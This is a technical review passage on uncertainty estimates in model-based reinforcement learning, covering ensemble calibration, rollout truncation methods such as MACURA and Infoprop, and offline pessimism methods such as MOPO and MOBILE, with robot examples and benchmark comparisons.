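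TS1 makes the world look more random than it is. Suppose a robot drifts sideways by a random amount at each step, with a variance of 0.01. Five networks have learned this variance correctly, but their mean steps are slightly off and differ from one another with a variance of 0.004. After 100 steps, the real drift has a variance of 1. TS1 picks a network at random at each step, which raises the variance per step to 0.014 and the total to 1.4. TS∞ keeps the same network for the whole rollout, so each network's error adds up in the same direction, and the variance between networks grows to 100² × 0.004 = 40. That is much larger, but the agent can tell that it comes from the models and not from the world.

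In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) show the same inflation in a simple learned system, where compounding error amplifies it. They warn that data from later rollout steps can harm policy learning. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, though, performance depended less on the choice of sampling scheme than on the choice of model.

### When the members agree and are wrong

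A short identity shows what disagreement can and cannot reveal. If y is the true mean outcome, then

(1/M) Σ(μₘ − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + (1/M) Σ(μₘ − μ̄)²

The average squared error of an ensemble's members equals the squared error of their average prediction plus their disagreement. Disagreement therefore can't exceed the members' average squared error, but it can be far smaller because it leaves out the error they share.

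Suppose that in every logged step, a motor's force rose in proportion to the command, up to a force of 1. The planner then tries a command twice as strong as any in the log. All five networks extend the same straight line and predict 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, but the real motor reaches its limit at 1.2. The average squared error is 0.644, of which 0.64 comes from the error the networks share and 0.004 from their disagreement. The agent can measure only the disagreement, which is less than 1% of the total. A planner optimizing for speed will pick this kind of command because the networks predict that it produces more force.

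Jiménez and colleagues produced a similar failure with an ensemble fitted to a curve that was hard to learn in one region and had almost no noise there. The networks missed the curve in much the same way, so they disagreed little, and their predicted variance was too high. The decomposition therefore misclassified uncertainty from the networks' ignorance as noise in the data. They also trained ten networks on each of 20 fresh datasets to measure how much predictions vary with the data and the starting weights. An ordinary ensemble underestimated this variation because all its members learn from one dataset, and resampling that dataset did not fully solve the problem. They advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

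The networks must also be large enough to represent the true dynamics, an assumption stated in the MACURA paper by Frauenknecht and colleagues. In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when they are too small. They trained networks on 5,000 points from the wavy curve y = x + sin 4x + sin 13x. Ensembles of networks with three hidden layers fitted the curve and disagreed outside the training range, as they should. Networks with a single hidden layer could not fit the curve everywhere, and their disagreement did not show where they were wrong. Monte Carlo dropout failed in the same way. The predicted variance did reveal the errors inside the training range, because predicting a high variance lowers the loss wherever errors are large, whatever their cause. An agent with a small model therefore has some reason to distrust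 it where the predicted variance is high, even though that variance is supposed to measure only aleatoric uncertainty.

An ensemble's design can limit how much its members disagree. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined RWM-U, a published world model for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Its five members share one large network, which holds 89% of each member's parameters, so their predictions can differ only through their small separate output layers. Training separate networks instead brought the spread of predictions closer to the error by a factor of 1.8 at 100 steps, although these networks also had more parameters in total, which may account for part of the gain.

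Finally, for disagreement between the networks to reveal the model's errors, the world has to keep following the rules it followed in the training data. Disagreement depends only on the state and action that the agent feeds in. If a motor wears out and nothing in the state records it, the networks make the same predictions as before, so their disagreement doesn't change. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studies a model that predicts image features, and found that an unobserved shove multiplied the physical error by 11 but left disagreement unchanged at that step.

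### Ranking errors and measuring their size

An uncertainty estimate ranks errors well if higher estimates go with larger errors. Spearman's rank correlation measures this, with 1 for a perfect match in order and 0 for no relation. An estimate is calibrated if its size also matches the typical size of the errors. With bell-shaped errors, 68% of outcomes should fall within one predicted standard deviation and 95% within two. Multiplying every estimate by ten would ruin the calibration without changing the ranking. An agent can choose the safer of two rollouts from the ranking alone, but it needs calibrated estimates to keep a robot's foot 10 cm from an edge.

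Lu and colleagues tested ranking in two ways on simulated robots. They trained ensembles on one dataset and measured their errors on others that different policies had collected. They also trained policies inside the model without any safeguard, picked the five that exploited it most, and replayed their imagined steps in the real simulator. The rank correlations with the true error were:

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
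|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest distance between two means | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

On HalfCheetah, every measure performed worse on the exploiting policies, where an agent needs it most. Ranking can also weaken on unfamiliar data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 in a latent world model on data similar to a task policy's, and 0.03 on data from random behaviour.

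Lu and colleagues also found that errors in long rollouts often came as spikes from which the rollout could recover, instead of growing steadily. With spikes defined as the worst 10% of errors, the ensemble's standard deviation was higher on a random spike than on a random ordinary step about 90% of the time. The worst 1% were harder to pick out. Average precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct averaged over alarm thresholds, was about 0.25. This is far better than chance but would still mean many false alarms.

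Singh tested ranking and calibration on RWM-U, using ten 20-second recordings of the robot walking. At 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Disagreement also ranked errors better than the step number did at every horizon of 8 steps or more, which suggests that the correlation doesn't arise only because disagreement and error both tend to rise as a rollout goes on. *Nothing to Disagree About*, however, found that in its model the step number alone ranked errors as well as disagreement did.

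The predicted spreads were far too small. One standard deviation should have covered 68% of outcomes but covered 16% after one step and 4.6% over 100 steps. To reach 68%, Singh had to multiply the spread by 6.6 for one step, 31 for 100 steps and 42 for 368. An agent that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty could correct a constant shortfall by giving the penalty more weight, but no single weight can correct a shortfall that grows with the horizon.

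Much of the growth occurs because the released code, in these tests, averages the ensemble's five predictions and feeds the average back to every member. The spread at step 100 therefore contains only one step's worth of disagreement. In the sideways-drift example, it would still be 0.004. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, as in TS∞, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. To train policies, the release instead uses one member per simulated robot, a scheme Singh did not test.

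The predicted variances had a separate fault. The code draws a random outcome from each predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the true outcome. On average that penalty is (μ − y)² + σ², where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation and y is the true outcome. It is lowest when σ is zero, so training pushed the networks towards predicting no randomness. RWM-U's developers had taken the low variances as a sign that the environment was nearly free of randomness.

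Recalibration helped only partly. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon, which restored coverage within one standard deviation on the released model. At 100 steps, however, two standard deviations still covered only 84% of outcomes instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. Each horizon needs its own multiplier because a correction for one step does not carry over to many. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) likewise found that an error margin set for one-step predictions quickly lost coverage when the model ran on its own output for five steps.

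The multipliers gave overall coverage of 67% at 100 steps, almost exactly right, on recordings that Singh's own retrained models had never seen. But only 72 of 180 checks on individual recordings and horizons fell within the accepted range. These results all come from one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh did not train a policy to see how much the miscalibration would hurt its performance.

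An overall figure can also hide poor calibration in the rare, safety-critical cases that Wang and colleagues warn about. If 97% of the robot's steps are on flat floor, where one standard deviation covers 70% of outcomes, and 3% are beside the stairs, where it covers 5%, the overall coverage is 68%.

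## How does an agent cut a rollout where its model becomes uncertain?

An agent that estimates uncertainty at every imagined step doesn't need the same horizon for every rollout. The robot can continue a rollout across the flat floor and end another as soon as it reaches the stairs. Its designers have to choose how much uncertainty to accept instead of how many steps to imagine.

### Keeping the least uncertain steps

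An early algorithm of this kind was M2AC, a descendant of MBPO that Pan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*, introduced. Their analysis considers an idealised rollout that follows the model while the model is accurate and switches to the real environment at the first step where it is not. The return of this mixed rollout differs from the true return by at most

(2r_max·ε/(1 − γ))·Σ γᵗw(t)

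Here ε is the model's largest error on the steps where the agent uses it, and w(t) is the probability that the rollout is still in the model at step t. Unlike the bounds of Janner and colleagues, this bound doesn't grow as the new policy moves away from the old one. The agent can't measure ε, but it can reduce w(t) by using the model less.

M2AC runs a batch of rollouts and ranks the new transitions at each step by how far one randomly chosen ensemble member differs from the other members combined. It keeps a fixed share for each step, choosing the transitions with the lowest scores, and subtracts a small penalty for uncertainty from their rewards. With ten-step rollouts, the share fell from 45% at the first step to 5% at the last. A rollout continued even after the agent rejected one of its transitions, so some of the training data started from states reached through a rejected step. Pan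 and colleagues found that this worked better than stopping the rollout, mainly because it produced more varied data.

When rollouts were limited to one step, M2AC did about as well as MBPO. As the limit rose to 4, 7 and 10 steps, MBPO's returns fell quickly, while M2AC could benefit from the extra length. M2AC also did much better than MBPO with random noise added to the actions, although its returns on the noisy Walker2d task still fell as rollouts grew longer.

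But a ranking only compares transitions with each other. M2AC keeps 45% of the first steps and discards the rest, whether the model is wrong about everything early in training or right about everything later on.

### A region where the agent trusts the model

Frauenknecht and colleagues make this criticism in the MACURA paper and replace the ranking with a threshold, κ. Their trusted set E contains the states where the ensemble's disagreement about what the policy's next action will do is below κ. (Their later work defines E over pairs of states and actions.) They measure disagreement by the average pairwise divergence, which in the earlier example was 0.001 on gravel and 4.1 on the wet stair. Each rollout starts from a logged state and runs until it leaves E or reaches 10 steps. The agent discards the step that crossed the threshold and trains on the ones before it.

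Their theorem compares the policy's real return with its return in the model, counting only the rewards up to the last step T before either the real or the imagined trajectory leaves E:

η_E(π) ≥ η̂_E(π) − 2r_max·Σ γᵗ(t + 1)Δ_E, summed from t = 0 to T

Δ_E is the model's largest total variation error inside E. The factor t + 1 appears because the errors add up from step to step, as in the simulation lemma.

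Suppose the robot's model has a largest error of 0.01 on the floor and 0.5 beside the stairs. With γ = 0.99 and T = 10, a trusted set E that contains only the floor gives a penalty of about 1.2 r_max. The largest possible return over those steps is 10.5 r_max, so the guarantee is useful. If E also included the area beside the stairs, the penalty would be about 62 r_max, more than the largest possible return, and the guarantee would be useless. The first penalty is small partly because the theorem covers so few steps and leaves all later rewards to the value function.

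The algorithm differs from the theorem in two ways. The agent can't observe when the real trajectory would have left E, so it cuts the rollout when the imagined trajectory leaves E. It also can't measure the true error, so it defines E by the ensemble's disagreement. When all the ensemble's members make the same mistake, as they did with the motor command beyond the motor's limit, the state is inside E even though the error there is large.

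After truncation, the agent also relies on its value function to estimate returns beyond E. If that estimate is too high at the foot of the stairs, the policy can still learn to walk there. MOReL, an offline method, therefore adds a penalty for leaving the known region.

### Setting MACURA's threshold

MACURA sets κ from the first step of each rollout. These steps start from logged states, where the model should be most accurate, so their disagreement serves as a baseline. In each round of several hundred rollouts, the agent finds the level of disagreement that 95% of first steps stay below. It averages this level over all rounds so far and multiplies the average by a scaling factor ξ. If the average is 0.2, ξ = 5 gives a threshold of 1, and the rollout stops at the wet stair. With ξ = 30, the threshold is 6, and the rollout continues up the stairs.

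Frauenknecht and colleagues kept the 95% level and the 10-step cap the same for every task but tuned ξ by trial, using 0.3 on Walker2d and 30 on Hopper. Setting ξ to 1 usually worked early in training, but later the model's uncertainty on the logged data fell so low that the threshold cut almost everything unfamiliar. The imagined data then covered too narrow a range of states, and learning became unstable, probably because the value function overfitted. Setting ξ too high let the policy exploit the model's errors. On Walker2d, the model was poor even on logged data, so the researchers had to set ξ below 1.

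MACURA learned faster than MBPO and M2AC, the other model-based methods tested, on most of five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, especially Ant and Humanoid. It also often ended with higher returns than SAC.

Some of this advantage came from exploration. In the main comparison, MACURA's real actions included noise that was correlated from one step to the next, while MBPO and M2AC acted without noise. With the same noise and a hand-tuned rollout schedule, MBPO could compete with MACURA on some tasks. The threshold also mattered, since replacing it with M2AC's ranking substantially reduced performance on Humanoid, as did removing the noise. The comparison with M2AC is weaker evidence because its code was not public and the researchers had trouble making their own version stable.

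### Infoprop

MACURA checks each step separately, so a rollout can accumulate many small errors without crossing the threshold, which is why MACURA needs the 10-step cap. Infoprop (Frauenknecht et al., 2025) keeps a running total of the information that the rollout has lost to model error. It also corrects the extra randomness from picking a new ensemble member at every step.

For a state with one number and an ensemble of M members, each step of the rollout works as follows:

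1. Fuse the members' predictions into one distribution, with variance σ̄² and mean μ̄, where 1/σ̄² = (1/M) Σ 1/σₘ² and μ̄ = σ̄²·(1/M) Σ μₘ/σₘ². Members that predict less randomness count for more.
2. Estimate the epistemic variance from how far the members' means lie from the fused mean: σ_Δ² = (1/M) Σ(μₘ − μ̄)².
3. Draw an ordinary prediction ŝ from a randomly chosen member, as MBPO does.
4. Calculate the gain, K = σ̄²/(σ̄² + σ_Δ²). This is the share of the variation in ŝ that comes from chance in the environment and not from the model's ignorance.
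5. Draw the next state from a corrected distribution with mean μ̄ + K(ŝ − μ̄) and variance (1 − K)σ̄².
6. Calculate the entropy of the corrected distribution, add it to the running total, and check both against their limits.

In the first step, Infoprop averages the members' values of 1/σₘ² instead of adding them, because the members all learn from the same log and may share errors. Five identical predictions therefore give the same variance as one. Adding the values would cut the variance to a fifth, which would be right only if the members' errors were independent. The correction in steps 4 and 5 is the update from the Kalman filter, which engineers use to recover a signal from noisy measurements.

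Suppose the fused prediction for how far the robot's foot will slide has an aleatoric variance of 0.09 square centimetres. If the epistemic variance is 0.01, then K = 0.09/0.10 = 0.9, and the corrected variance is 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009. This is the variance that remains in the slide distance once the agent knows the model's prediction. If the epistemic variance is 0.09, K falls to 0.5 and the remaining variance rises to 0.045.

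| Epistemic variance | Gain K | Unresolved variance | Entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 5.3 |
| 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.045 | 6.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.082 | 6.9 |

Entropy measures how many bits it would take, on average, to specify the true value. For a continuous quantity this number falls towards minus infinity as the variance approaches zero. Infoprop therefore divides the range of values into bins of width Δz and measures the entropy as

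H = ½ log₂(2πe·σ̃²) − log₂ Δz

where σ̃² is the unresolved variance. The table uses bins 0.01 cm wide. With a perfect model, the value lies in one known bin and the paper treats the entropy as zero. The formula doesn't enforce this, however. It is an approximation for bins that are narrow compared with the spread, and it turns negative when σ̃ falls below about a quarter of the bin width. In code, it needs a lower limit on either the entropy or the variance.

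### What the correction can and can't remove

Averaged over many draws, the corrected states have a variance of Kσ̄² + (1 − K)σ̄² = σ̄², so uncertainty about the model no longer adds to the simulated randomness. In the earlier example of a robot drifting sideways, the usual sampling scheme raised the variance after 100 steps from 1 to 1.4, and Infoprop would bring it back to 1.

Infoprop doesn't correct errors in a rollout's average position, because it assumes that the fused mean has no systematic error inside the trusted region. In the drift example, each network's mean step is slightly wrong, with a variance of 0.004 between networks. Even if the five networks' errors were independent, their average would typically be off by about 0.03 per step. After 100 steps, the cloud of rollouts would have the correct width but would be nearly 3 units from where it should be.

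Infoprop also assumes that the networks do not underestimate the environment's randomness. This matters because the unresolved variance can never exceed σ̄², however much the networks disagree. Suppose they predict a variance of 1 on gravel and 0.01 on an unfamiliar stair, with epistemic variances of 0.1 and 1.3 respectively. The unresolved variance is then 0.091 on gravel and 0.0099 on the stair, so Infoprop would rate the stair as safer. This can happen because, as Chua and colleagues pointed out, the variance a network predicts far from its data can take any value.

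### Two reasons to stop

The first stopping rule applies to individual steps. After each retraining, the agent calculates the entropy of the model's one-step predictions on its logged data. It then ends any rollout that reaches a step where the prediction has higher entropy than 99% of those on the logged data.

The second rule limits the information lost over the whole rollout. The agent takes the 1st percentile of entropy among its logged predictions, multiplies it by 100, and ends the rollout when the accumulated loss exceeds the result. The rollout can therefore lose as much information as 100 very precise steps would. Infoprop applies both rules separately to each number in the state and ends the rollout when any number exceeds either limit. Frauenknecht and colleagues used the same settings (99%, 1% and 100) in all of their main experiments.

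The budget depends on the bin width. If the most precise 1% of predictions have an entropy of 5.3 bits or less, as in the second row of the table, the budget is about 529 bits. A rollout that loses 6.5 bits per step then lasts about 82 steps. Making the bins ten times wider lowers every entropy by 3.3 bits, so the same rollout lasts about 63 steps, even though the robot and the model are the same.

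### Longer rollouts in simulation

One experiment trained an agent on Hopper for 120,000 real steps and compared its imagined states with those in its log. MBPO's rollouts spread widely within 11 steps, while Infoprop's stayed close to the real distribution for up to 100. MACURA's rollouts, when also allowed 100 steps, were consistent at first but not over the full length.

During training, MBPO with Infoprop performed at least as well as MACURA and much better than standard MBPO on HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant. Its rollouts were much longer than those of the other two methods on every task except Ant, where they grew shorter as training went on. The researchers suggest that the model had overfitted its earliest data.

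On Humanoid, it learned more slowly than MACURA and became unstable towards the end. The researchers suspect that the value function overfitted, since the imagined data still matched the real data and model error therefore seems an unlikely cause. They then varied the first stopping rule on Hopper. Tightening the limit from the standard 99% to 97% gave the most accurate imagined data but unstable learning, while loosening it to 99.99% made learning more stable. Adding layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal signals on a steady scale, made learning stable even at 97%. The most accurate rollouts are therefore not always the best to learn from, unless the learning algorithm is adapted to them.

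### Eleven minutes on a real robot

Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Learning to Race in Minutes*, used Infoprop to train the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot, to race around a track. The robot can't turn directly, so it steers through gyroscopic effects and contact with the ground, both of which are hard to simulate accurately. The training used no physics simulator. After the robot drove with its current policy, a computing cluster retrained the world model on the new data and improved the policy in imagined rollouts. The robot then drove with the new policy.

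The first minute of data came from a person steering the robot with a joystick through an approximate model predictive controller. The learned policy completed its first lap after six minutes of real experience and performed best after 11 minutes. It averaged 0.5 metres per second, against 0.15 for the joystick-driven controller, and completed more than three times as many laps. Unlike that controller, it took fast corners by letting the wheel slip in a controlled way.

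In their 2026 position paper, Frauenknecht and colleagues say this substantially outperformed a nonlinear MPC baseline, and also report safety filters built on Infoprop. The result shows that long imagined rollouts can be accurate enough to train a fast, unstable robot. But the baseline was not designed for racing, and the demonstration was one training run on one track. Subhasish and colleagues also didn't train the robot without the stopping rules, so it isn't clear how much those rules contributed to the success.

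### Truncation while training the model

Cutting rollouts where the model is uncertain can also help to train the world model itself. Some models learn from whole rollouts, which makes them more accurate over many steps but takes a lot of computation. Early in training, the model is still poor, so the later steps of a long rollout contain little useful information. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) therefore end these rollouts early when the ensemble's predictions differ too much.

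Their model used the design of RWM-U, the ANYmal D model that Singh tested. They trained it on about 6 million transitions from a simulated robot, starting with 50 rounds of one-step prediction and 10 rounds with the full horizon of 32 steps. At the end of this warm-up, they recorded the typical disagreement at the second step of a rollout and used it as the threshold. After that, each batch of rollouts ran for at least 4 steps and stopped when its average disagreement reached the threshold, or at step 32. The rollouts grew longer as the model improved.

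| Training method | 32-step error | 160-step error | Rollout steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| RWM-U | 0.321 | 0.419 | 4,800 |
| Adaptive truncation | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations of the data. Adaptive truncation was as accurate at 32 steps as fixed 32-step training and used about 72% less rollout computation. Its final model also had the lowest error over 160 steps. Fixed 8-step training was more accurate at 32 steps, but its accuracy fell faster after that.

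Monte Carlo dropout was harder to use because its estimates depend on the share of units the agent switches off. At shares of 10% and 40%, the rollouts stayed at the 4-step minimum. They grew longer only at 80%, and that model was less accurate than the ensemble.

In a further experiment, Zymla and colleagues recorded the rollout lengths from an adaptive run and trained a new model on the same schedule without measuring uncertainty. The new model was as accurate as the adaptive one, so the benefit came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them at a good pace. Measuring uncertainty helped find that pace without manual tuning, but the experiment gives no evidence that it identified particular states where the model was wrong. Policies trained in the adaptive and fixed-horizon models also performed about equally well, so the better predictions didn't clearly help the robot.

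### What justifies a threshold?

MACURA and Infoprop set their uncertainty limits from the model's uncertainty on logged data, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* does the same with no fixed cap on rollout length. This lets the threshold adapt to each task and to the model's progress. But it also treats the model's usual uncertainty as acceptable, however large that is. M2AC's ranking has the same weakness. In the first round of rollouts with ξ = 1, for example, MACURA's rule accepts about 95% of first steps whether the model typically misplaces the robot's foot by 5 millimetres or 5 centimetres, although the rule can become stricter in later rounds.

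A threshold set from single steps may also correspond to a different amount of error later in a rollout. In Singh's tests of RWM-U, disagreement increasingly understated the error as the rollout went on, so a constant threshold would have allowed larger errors at later steps.

Researchers can tune the threshold by training policies with different values and comparing them in the real environment, as Frauenknecht and colleagues did for ξ. This takes extra real experience, which a world model is supposed to save, and it isn't possible with a fixed dataset. The best value also depends on the learning algorithm, as the Hopper experiment with layer normalisation showed.

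Zymla and colleagues call their threshold a heuristic and suggest a conformal one instead. A conformal threshold would be set using rollouts held back from training, so that it covers a stated share of errors. That coverage is guaranteed only for rollouts that resemble the held-back ones, and a policy that is still improving will reach new states.

Even a guarantee on the size of the error would not determine how much error is safe, because that depends on where the robot is. A foot placed 2 centimetres from where the model predicted makes no difference in the middle of the floor, but it can cause a fall at the edge of a stair. A single threshold on uncertainty applies the same limit in both places.

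## What happens when an agent treats uncertain futures as bad ones?

If the robot ends an imagined rollout at the foot of the stairs, it still has to estimate the return beyond them. A pessimistic agent assumes that return is low. Researchers developed many forms of pessimism for offline reinforcement learning.

### Mistakes that the agent never discovers

When the dataset is fixed, the robot can't try an action, fall, and add that fall to the model's training data. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can run up wet stairs, the policy keeps training on those imagined runs, and the error doesn't show up until someone deploys the policy.

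Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) point out in *Offline Robotic World Model* that such a dataset may also contain mostly safe behaviour and therefore lack failures and recoveries. A model trained on data with very few falls has little basis for predicting them.

Imagined rollouts can still help. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, ran MBPO on 12 datasets from D4RL, a collection of logs used to compare offline methods. MBPO beat SAC, which has no model, on 11 of the 12, but its results were erratic. On a HalfCheetah dataset that included expert data, it scored 9.7, on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. A policy that imitated the logged actions scored 35.8.

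### MOPO's lower bound

MOPO, which Yu and colleagues built on MBPO, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each imagined reward. The size of the penalty comes from a lower bound on the policy's real return.

To derive the bound, let a policy π run in the model for its first j steps and in the real environment from then on, and call its expected return Wⱼ. Then W₀ is the real return η(π), and as j grows, Wⱼ approaches the return in the model, η̂(π). Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ differ only in whether the model or the environment produces one particular transition. The effect of that transition is

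G(s, a) = E_model[V(s′)] − E_real[V(s′)]

where V is the policy's real value function and s′ is the next state. Adding up the differences between successive values of Wⱼ gives

η̂(π) − η(π) = γ·Σ γᵗ E[G(sₜ, aₜ)]

where the average covers the states that π visits in the model. The agent can't calculate G because it knows neither V nor the real dynamics, but it can limit how large G can be. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, V lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ). A model that misplaces a share D(s, a) of the probability can therefore change the expected value by at most D(s, a)·r_max/(1 − γ). Replacing G with this limit gives MOPO's bound:

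η(π) ≥ Σ γᵗ E[r(sₜ, aₜ) − λu(sₜ, aₜ)], with λ = γ·r_max/(1 − γ)

The bound holds if u(s, a) is at least as large as D(s, a) for every state and action. Yu and colleagues call such a u an admissible error estimator. They also give a version that measures error by Wasserstein distance, but it requires a limit on how sharply V changes between nearby states, which generally can't be verified from a fixed dataset.

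The agent can now treat r − λu as its reward and maximise it with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Unlike the bounds of Janner and colleagues, this bound penalises error at the states where it occurs. But the penalty is large. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99 r_max, so misplacing 1% of the probability reduces the reward by 0.99 r_max, almost the most the agent could earn in a step.

If the algorithm finds the policy π̂ with the highest penalised return, a second result compares π̂ with any other policy π:

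η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λ·ε_u(π)

Here ε_u(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's imagined rollouts. The factor of 2 appears because the penalty and the model's underestimate of π can both make π's penalised return lower than its real return. For the policy that collected the data, u should be small, so the agent should do nearly as well as that policy or better.

### How λ changes the choice

Suppose the robot can walk around the stairs (plan A) or climb them (plan B). Plan A has a predicted return of 10 with a total uncertainty of 1, and plan B has a predicted return of 14 with a total uncertainty of 6. Their penalised returns are 10 − λ and 14 − 6λ, which are equal at λ = 0.8. The robot could also stand still, for a return of 6 with no uncertainty.

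| λ | Plan A, around the stairs | Plan B, over the stairs | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | −16 | 6 |

The robot climbs the stairs when λ is below 0.8, walks around them when it is between 0.8 and 4, and stays still when it is above 4. If climbing would really return 12, walking around returns 2 less. If climbing would return only 3, it returns 7 less than plan A, assuming A's prediction is right. A log without stair-climbing doesn't show which return is correct.

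### MOPO in practice

Yu and colleagues tested the version of MOPO that sets u to the largest standard deviation any ensemble member predicts. This is the measure that ranked gravel and the wet stair in the wrong order. They acknowledge that this measure has no theoretical guarantee, and *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) also describes MOPO's practical penalty as a heuristic.

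MOPO's heuristic penalty nevertheless worked well on tasks that required new behaviour. For one task, Yu and colleagues took a log of a simulated cheetah running and changed the rewards to favour jumping. The best logged run had a return of 1,809 under the new rewards, while MOPO averaged 4,017. Without the penalty, the average was −981, and results varied enormously between training runs. Penalising the model's true error, which can be computed only with a simulator, gave 3,819, so the heuristic did no worse on this task. On a standard HalfCheetah dataset, penalising the true error did somewhat better, with 6,984 against 6,406.

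A second task showed the limits of this generalisation. The log came from a four-legged "ant" running straight ahead, but the agent was now rewarded for running at an angle. At 30 degrees, MOPO slightly beat the best logged run. At 60 degrees its average return was 841, less than half the best run's 1,954, and at 90 degrees it was negative. The penalty therefore didn't stop the agent from learning policies worse than behaviour already in its data.

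### An absorbing state

MOReL, developed at the same time by Kidambi and colleagues, uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. *VIPO* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes MOReL's measure of uncertainty as the largest difference between any two ensemble members. When that difference exceeds the threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state that it can never leave, with a negative reward at every step. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of −1 per step, entering this state is worth −100. If the robot would reach the stairs after 12 steps, this lowers its discounted return from the start of the rollout by about 89.

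MACURA uses the value function to estimate the return beyond its threshold. MOReL sets that return itself, which discourages the policy from leaving known regions, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But it also treats a brief crossing of uncertain ground as permanent failure. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty lets the policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground. If the route over the stairs has two uncertain steps followed by a well-known landing, MOPO penalizes only those two steps, while MOReL penalizes the robot from the first uncertain step onward.

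### Moving the pessimism elsewhere

COMBO, from 2021, trains a value function for state-action pairs. Instead of estimating uncertainty, it lowers the function's estimates on imagined data relative to those on logged data. It treats imagined transitions as less reliable, so it can undervalue accurate ones. Chen and colleagues list its average score on 12 D4RL datasets as 66.8, against 61.6 for CQL, the model-free method it extends.

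RAMBO, from 2022, makes the model itself pessimistic. It trains the model to lower the policy's value while still fitting the logged transitions, and trains the policy to do well in that model. The logged data tightly constrain the model's predictions on gravel, but on the unfamiliar stair the model can predict the worst slip. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* treats both RAMBO and MOPO as ways of maximising return under the worst plausible model. That worst-case return is a lower bound on real return only if the plausible models include the real environment. RAMBO averaged 67.7, and its 77.9 on HalfCheetah's medium-quality data was the best score among the five older model-based methods. But it scored only 56.7 on Walker2d's medium-expert data, where MOPO scored 112.9.

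MOBILE, from 2023, measures how much an ensemble's predictions differ in value. Each ensemble member predicts a next state, and the agent calculates the bootstrapping target, r + γV(s′), for each prediction. The penalty grows with the spread of these targets. On the flat floor, five predictions of where the foot will land may differ by several centimetres but still lead to states worth 90 each, so the penalty is zero. At the edge of a stair, four may lead to states worth 90 and one to a fall worth 20, so the state values have a standard deviation of 28. MOBILE can therefore penalise the same physical error differently in different places. It assumes V is accurate enough to distinguish the outcomes. MOBILE averaged 80.0, about 10 points above MOPO.

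LEQ, from 2024, combines imagined rewards over several horizons of a longer rollout with later value estimates, then fits the value function to a low expectile of the results. An expectile is like an average that weights outcomes above and below it differently. If half the rollouts return 10 and half return 0, the average is 5. A 10% expectile gives the outcomes above it a weight of 0.1 and those below it a weight of 0.9, so it lies at 1. Using a low expectile assumes that bad imagined outcomes are a useful guide to risk. But the expectile also falls when outcomes vary by chance, so it can make the robot avoid gravel even when the model represents it perfectly.

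In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot receives a reward only when it reaches the end of a maze. Chen and colleagues report an average success rate across six mazes of 61.0% for LEQ and 0% for MOBILE. Longer rollouts can carry information about a distant reward back to earlier states, but these results don't separate that effect from the expectile's.

### The scores in 2026

VIPO (Chen et al., ICML 2026) is meant to improve the model before any penalty applies. It estimates the value of the data-collecting policy once from the logged transitions and once from the model's predictions. If the model were perfect and the log large enough, the two estimates would agree. VIPO adds their squared difference to the model's training loss, then passes the trained model to an existing method such as MOBILE.

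| Method | Where the pessimism enters | D4RL, 12 datasets | NeoRL, 9 datasets | AntMaze, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Rewards | 70.3 | 28.5 | – |
| MOReL | Absorbing state | 64.4 | – | – |
| COMBO | Values of imagined data | 66.8 | – | – |
| RAMBO | Adversarial model | 67.7 | – | – |
| MOBILE | Spread of value targets | 80.0 | 60.7 | 0.0 |
| LEQ | Low expectile of returns | 76.9 | – | 61.0 |
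| VIPO with MOBILE | As in MOBILE, with a better model | 83.6 | 73.3 | – |
| VIPO with LEQ | As in LEQ, with a better model | – | – | 64.9 |

NeoRL is a harder test because its data come from more deterministic policies and cover fewer states and actions. MOPO did much worse on it than CQL, a model-free method that averaged 56.1. MOBILE beat CQL by only 4.6 points, and VIPO raised MOBILE's score by another 12.6.

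VIPO also cut the model's one-step prediction error on held-out D4RL data by about 30% on average, but more than half of that reduction came from a single HalfCheetah dataset. In the hardest AntMaze task, switching to VIPO's model lowered LEQ's success rate from 55.8% to 26.5%. VIPO compares values only for the old policy, so agreement between them doesn't show that the model is accurate in the states a new policy will reach.

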